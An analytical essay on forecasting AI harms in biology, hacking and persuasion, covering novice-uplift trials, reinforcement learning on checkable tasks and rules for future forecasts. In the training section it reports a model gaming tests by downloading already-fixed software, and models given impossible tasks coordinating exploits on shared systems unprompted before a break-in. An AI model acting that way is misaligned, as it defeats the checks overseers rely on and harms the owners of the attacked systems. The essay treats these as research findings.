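The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for someone who has never done them, or pictured beginners with a patient supervisor. There were only 17 virologists, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest more than three-quarters of the time, so the ranking of the groups is fairly reliable but far from certain.

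The virologists were too optimistic about novices in general, but they look better on how much AI would multiply novices' chances of success. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, the smallest increase among these groups, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

The superforecasters may still have been right about how much AI would multiply the success rate. So few novices finished that the trial can't rule out a doubling, or even the factor of 2.25 that the medians for all 77 forecasters imply. The trial clearly shows that forecasters expected far too many people to finish, but it is weaker evidence that they overestimated AI's relative effect, even though slightly fewer people completed all three tasks with AI than without it.

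Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how surprising the results were, but it was probably sensible, because the estimates also covered outbreaks that novices didn't cause, such as those from accidental leaks at professional laboratories.

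### Opposite errors in biology

Forecasters thus expected AI to match the best virologists on a test more than five years later than it did. They also expected about five times as many AI-assisted novices to finish the laboratory work as actually did. General pessimism or optimism about AI can't explain both errors.

A single mistaken belief could explain why forecasters underestimated how soon models would pass the test and overestimated how much they would help people. Suppose a forecaster thinks that answering questions about failed experiments requires the kind of skill people acquire in the lab. That forecaster will expect AI, which has no lab experience, to take a long time to pass, and will expect a model that does well to be a very good teacher. If models can pass mostly through wide reading, they will pass earlier and help less than the forecaster expects. The surveys didn't test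 this explanation, but it fits both results. It also fits the finding that participants in Active Site's trial often ended up with the wrong materials after consulting models that did well on biology tests.

The pattern may not extend far beyond laboratory work. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year at their December 2025 sales rate, and Epoch AI puts the result at $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. Customers don't pay that much for high test scores alone, so these forecasters underestimated at least one sign of practical usefulness by nearly half. Cotra's individual forecasts were also too high for test scores and too low for revenue.

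No comparable survey covered how much AI would help novice hackers, so we can't tell from the forecasts whether people would have overestimated its practical help there too.

### Forecasts still open

Some forecasts come due within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and an upper end of about 40 hours. METR's November result of roughly a work week is already near that upper end, though METR has changed its tasks since her forecast, as she expected.

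She also gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by then. She thought that if people lost control that soon, the most likely cause would be AI research becoming automated in the middle of the year and then accelerating very fast.

*AI and biological risk* gives one forecaster's median dates for a sequence within biology:

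- By late 2025, AI can help novices acquire and use existing biological weapons.
- By late 2026, it can help experts develop new ones.
- By early 2028, it can help novices develop new ones.

The sequence usefully separates novices from experts and old weapons from new, but it is hard to score because "can support" might mean anything from saving someone an afternoon to enabling work they could not otherwise do. The second date has now arrived. OpenAI's Critical level for biology describes much the same ability as the one forecast for that date, and OpenAI rated its newest models below that level in November 2026. If its ratings are right, the forecast was too early.

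A wider group of experts expects something other than biology to cause serious harm first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

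Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This is close to a direct forecast of the order in which dangers would arrive, and it puts infrastructure failures and hacking ahead of biological attack. The threshold of 50 deaths is a large part of the reason. A faulty control system could kill 50 people, and the same forecasters might rank the dangers differently if the question required a million deaths.

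Persuasion hardly appears in that ranking, but it figures in the same survey's forecasts of cybercrime. The median expert expects losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, or to $46 billion if it progresses slowly. Many respondents thought deception would drive the increase, through deepfakes and messages tailored to each victim. A forecaster could therefore be right that cybercrime will soar even if most of the money goes to scammers who persuade victims to pay without breaking into a computer.

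Experts in this survey gave an even chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the question covered only first releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

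*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. The predictions cover hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He named biological, chemical and cyber risks as the main concerns of companies and government institutes, without putting any first.

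Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either a model that anyone can download or a company's own leading model with poor safeguards. This is a fairly safe prediction, since it rules out little besides a well-protected leading model. Critics could also argue after any attack that the safeguards must have been poor because they failed.

The $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026 was about six times the Belfer standard's financial threshold but far below the $100 billion in the survey of experts. Hacking could produce a major event by the Belfer standard years before it produced one by the survey's. To meet the Belfer standard, the Binance theft would also have to be terrorism and have been enabled by AI. Most people would say that a state's theft of cryptocurrency isn't terrorism, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether AI enabled this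 one.

The forecasts for a repeat of Active Site's trial are easier to score. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, a range too narrow for the trial to resolve. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce three to eight successes.

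Seven per cent looks low, because newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held back the novices in 2025. Forecasters may have overcorrected after one surprising result. They had also considered a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That result would raise their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak to 0.7%.

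## Why hacking moved ahead, and how to forecast the next order

AI models had been further ahead in biology than in hacking on questions with a right answer, but hacking overtook biology when it came to carrying out whole tasks. A good explanation has to fit both facts. At least five explanations are possible, and several can be true at once, because some concern what models can do and others what people have done with them.

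### Learning from tasks a computer can check

Hacking may simply be easier to train. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes its method unusually fully in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). For coding, it works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a software project with a bug to fix, on an isolated computer.
2. It tries to fix the same bug 16 separate times.
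3. A program runs tests on each attempt and marks it as a pass or a fail.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it does more of what it did in the successful attempts and less of what it did in the failures.

In the simplest version, the software compares each mark with the average for the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and Xiaomi discards the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that their model can do only some of the time.

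Xiaomi trained on 1,568 tasks at once, or about 25,000 attempts per round. The whole run cost $2.6 million and raised its larger model's score on a coding test from 58.4 to 72.6.

A hacker needs much of what this training teaches, such as reading unfamiliar code, using a terminal, and changing course when something fails. Security tasks are also easy to mark. Xiaomi gives its model a program with a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. A simple check then shows whether the program crashed in the right way and place. OSS-Fuzz, a project that hunts for bugs in public software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on. More advanced attacks can also be marked automatically. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a computer checks 16 separate achievements in an attack on browser software, with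 no human or AI judge.

It is less clear whether Claude Mythos Preview picked up hacking as a by-product of coding. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post written without inside information, suggests that Anthropic did, because hacking scores jumped much further than scores in most other areas, which usually happens when a developer trains for a skill directly. The DeepLearning.AI account deserves more weight because it presumably comes from Anthropic, which knows how it trained the model.

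Whether hacking skill comes automatically with coding skill matters for forecasting. If it does, nobody can build an excellent coding agent without also building a capable hacker. If hacking needs special training, a cautious developer can leave that training out. That might not help for long, since, according to the blog post's forecast, people will reproduce the skill in freely downloadable models within a year.

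Automatic marking can also go wrong. In some of Xiaomi's runs, the model "fixed" a bug by downloading a later version of the software that already contained the repair. Looking for loopholes like this is similar to hacking, so this training may accidentally teach a little hacking. A timeline of the Hugging Face break-in, cited by CSIS, supports that suspicion. Weeks before the attack, models that had mistakenly received impossible tasks were using shared systems to coordinate exploits, though nobody had told them to hack.

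Laboratory work gives much slower feedback. A laboratory running 100 week-long experiments at a time would need 250 weeks, or nearly five years, to match the number of attempts in a single round of Xiaomi's training. When an experiment fails, the cause may be contaminated cells or a clumsy technician rather than bad instructions. Biology exam questions, however, have answer keys, and models can learn the answers from published text. The way models are trained could therefore explain both biology's early lead on tests and hacking's later lead on whole tasks.

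In persuasion, the feedback is noisy. People react so differently to the same argument that a developer needs a lot of them to tell a good chatbot from a slightly better one. A rule of thumb for comparing two averages is

*n* ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

where *n* is the number of people in each group, σ is the typical spread of their reactions and δ is the difference to be detected. If reactions vary by 20 points and the better chatbot is one point more persuasive, each chatbot needs 6,400 conversations. At nine minutes each, that is 960 hours of human attention per chatbot.

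Hackenburg and colleagues found a partial way around this. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but added only 0.63 points for the leading developers' models.

One of their results seems to conflict with the idea that persuasion is hard to train. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. Something in OpenAI's ordinary training seems to have made the model more persuasive, and outsiders don't know what it was.

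### What customers pay for

Companies sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to build thousands of practice tasks for them. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* suggests that Anthropic's focus on coding had given it most of what it would need to train a model to hack. There was no comparable open market for political persuasion. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited it.

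But demand can't be the main reason. Few customers pay for competition mathematics, yet AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years before most forecasters expected. New medicines are extremely valuable, but AI still helps scientists less with laboratory work than with desk work. Mathematics is much easier to check than laboratory work, which favours the training explanation. Demand probably affects how much training developers pay for more than how much a model learns from each attempt.

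### Missing rungs

Hacking also happens entirely on computers, whereas biological attacks require materials and hands-on skill, and mass persuasion requires an audience. In CSIS's metaphor of ladders and gates, these requirements are rungs that AI doesn't supply.

| Outcome behind the gate | Rungs AI can add | Rungs it doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company | Finding flaws, writing the attack, carrying it out | Sometimes none |
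| Releasing a dangerous virus | Instructions, help with failed experiments | Materials, a laboratory, physical work |
| Swinging an election | Arguments, any number of messages | An audience that listens |
| Building a nuclear weapon | Design calculations, advice on enrichment | Enriched uranium, specialised factories |

CSIS cites research suggesting that even in the nuclear case, AI advice could help a state that already has nuclear scientists and a civilian programme.

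Karnofsky suggests deciding which rungs AI can add by imagining it as an expert who works remotely. Such an expert can write code, make plans and talk a novice through a procedure, but can't hold a pipette or recruit a spy in person.

An advertising test found little audience for political chatbots. Chen and colleagues paid for an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with one. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the chatbot would persuade strangers on social media as well as it persuaded paid survey participants.

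The evidence from biology is more mixed. AI helped people more with written protocols than with laboratory work, as we would expect if the obstacles were manual skill and materials. But Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the novices' failures to choices made at a computer, so bad advice was a barrier too.

### Warnings that changed the outcome

Early alarm about biology led developers to install safeguards. If these worked, the absence of attacks is partly a result of the warnings.

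Suppose a warning was right, and without safeguards there would have been a 20% chance of an attack in a given year. If safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, that chance falls to 2%. A year without an attack is then 98% likely, compared with 100% if the warning was entirely wrong, so such a year is very weak evidence against the warning.

Filters can't explain why novices gained so little in the laboratory in 2025, because the researchers had switched them off. They may still explain part of the record of attacks.

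Warnings changed the outcome in hacking too. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies and other organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. Axios also quoted an estimate that other companies would release similar models within six to 18 months.

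Criminals kept hacking with weaker models, but no similar misuse is known in biology. Safeguards on the best models therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two fields. Weaker models may be good enough for profitable hacking but not for making a virus, or far fewer people may want to release a virus.

### How many people would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people would attempt a biological attack. The report covers attacks that cause an epidemic, carried out by individuals or groups of up to five. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack.

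| | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic caused this way | 0.15% | About 1% |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that newly capable people are less likely to try. In any year, about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would make an attempt, compared with 0.06 in a million graduates who have AI's help.

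Righetti also assumes that one attempt in five starts an epidemic. Dividing the yearly risk by one-fifth gives roughly one attempt every 130 years without the AI and one every 20 years with it. These estimates are very uncertain: the 90% range for the yearly risk with the AI is 0.15% to 13%. But if the central figures are roughly right, AI could make nearly a million people capable of an attack, and there would probably still be no recorded incidents for years.

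Hacking attracts far more people than biological attacks do because it is profitable. A criminal can extort one company after another, while most people who could make a biological virus have nothing to gain from releasing it. This largely explains why harm from AI-assisted hacking was recorded so quickly. It doesn't affect AI models' test scores, which rise whether or not anybody wants to attack.

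### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that customers may order online. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran argues that these laboratories are removing the need for years of hands-on training. Teran expected systems that design, run and refine experiments in a continuous loop to appear within 6 to 18 months.

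| If this is the main reason biology lags | As automated laboratories spread |
|---|---|
| Slow feedback in training | Models practise on real experiments and improve quickly at laboratory work |
| Weak commercial demand | Little changes unless customers such as drug companies pay for it |
| Missing physical steps | Novices succeed more often, even with today's models |
| Safeguards | The danger depends on whether the laboratories check customers and orders |
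| Few willing attackers | Many more people could make a virus, but attacks remain very rare |

Without waiting for this to happen, researchers could repeat the novice trial with an extra group that sends its instructions to a robot. If that group did much better, the obstacle was manual skill, but if its members ordered the wrong DNA and still failed, it was poor advice. A developer could also train two copies of a model, one on ordinary coding and the other on coding plus security tasks, and compare how well they hack.

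The spread of powerful models will test whether safeguards have been limiting serious attacks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If serious attacks rise sharply once people can download such models and remove their filters, restrictions were probably holding attackers back. If little changes, it becomes more likely that attackers lacked interest or the skill to use the models.

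On present evidence, models' training and the lack of physical steps in hacking best explain why models could complete whole hacks before they could help novices finish laboratory work. The number of willing attackers matters most in explaining the record of harm.

### The slowest step

A simple model brings these pieces together. A hazard needs several things at once, so it arrives only when the last of them is in place:

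*T* = max(knowledge, execution, materials or audience, willing actor)

Each term is the date on which somebody first meets that condition, and *T* is the latest of the dates. These are invented:

| Step | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2031 | 2031 |
| Execution | 2034 | 2038 |
| Materials, or access to targets | 2030 | 2032 |
| Willing actor | 2030 | 2033 |
| **Hazard arrives** | **2034** | **2038** |

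Hacking arrives four years before biology. If automated laboratories brought biology's execution date forward from 2038 to 2032 and nothing else changed, the last missing requirement would be a willing actor, and biology would arrive in 2033, a year before hacking. If a better chatbot had instead supplied the biological knowledge in 2029 rather than 2031, neither arrival date would have changed.

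Amodei's 2023 forecast, one of the early warnings about biology, was largely right about knowledge, but the later steps turned out to be slower, at least for novices.

The dates also depend on the attacker. A national laboratory already has equipment and trained staff, so it may need AI only to design something new. In persuasion, the owner of a popular assistant already has the audience that a troll farm lacks. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A forecaster should work out *T* for each kind of attacker and take the earliest.

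A forecaster who puts a best guess for each step into the formula will tend to expect the hazard too early, unless attackers have several alternative routes. Suppose two independent steps are each equally likely to be complete in 2030 or 2034. The average date for each is 2032, but the hazard arrives in 2030 only if both steps are complete by then. The chance of that is 25%, so the hazard's average date is 2033. With four such steps, the chance of the hazard arriving in 2030 falls to about 6%.

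Many of the experts Righetti interviewed would object to the idea of a slowest step. They compared the defences against bioterrorism to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and said that no single barrier stops every attempt. Suppose there are three barriers and each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, so that one in 1,000 succeeds. If AI weakens one barrier so that it stops only half, five in 1,000 succeed, even though no barrier has failed completely.

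The experts are right about how often attacks will succeed, and anyone estimating that should multiply probabilities, as Righetti does. The slowest-step model has the narrower purpose of helping forecasters identify which change would bring a hazard forward most, and so which trends to watch.

### Rules for the next forecast

**A forecast should name its measure.** Karnofsky shows that this is possible even for persuasion, by asking whether AI greatly reduces the cost of changing one vote. But measures go out of date, as OpenAI's persuasion rating and the virologists' test both did. Karnofsky suggests deciding in advance on the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but a pass would be hard to dismiss.

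**Forecasters should estimate each step separately.** Someone who had done this in 2023 could have been right about virology questions and still doubtful about laboratory work. A fair objection is that a long list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Four independent steps with a 70% chance each have only a 24% chance overall. But progress on one step often comes with progress on the others. If the first step has a 70% chance, and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are complete, the total is 51%. Forecasters should therefore estimate each step assuming the previous ones have happened, and leave some probability for routes that nobody has listed.

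**Forecasts should state which safeguards they assume.** Righetti's estimates explicitly assume no further safeguards. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster can always claim that safeguards prevented it. That excuse is much weaker if the forecaster published two estimates beforehand, one with safeguards and one without, because a trial can help to test the second.

**Trends are worth using where they exist**, but progress in hacking has sometimes outpaced them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's researchers measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. The sum was doubling every 1.1 months,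 and they expected growth to level off eventually. Instead, the doubling time fell to 0.7 months.

These are real failures, but experts who had no trend to follow were wrong about the virology test by more than five years. An error of seven months is small by comparison. Forecasters can also use past errors to decide how wide to make the range around their next forecast.

Forecasters also have to match a trend to the right step of an attack. An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, and Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump only in exploiting. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so much of the rise may have come from spending rather than from a better ability to find them.

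**Forecasts should separate likelihood from severity.** Karnofsky asks separately how soon a capability might emerge and how much damage it could do. He notes that NotPetya, one of the worst cyberattacks on record, cost an estimated $10 billion, while Covid-19 cost trillions, and he considers the case for extreme damage weaker for hacking than for some of the other areas he examined.

A government has one budget, so it must eventually weigh the two together, but it should estimate each one first. A 50% chance of losing $20 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $10 billion, yet the first will probably happen much sooner. A government that expected both could sensibly start by fixing software and still spend as much on vaccines.
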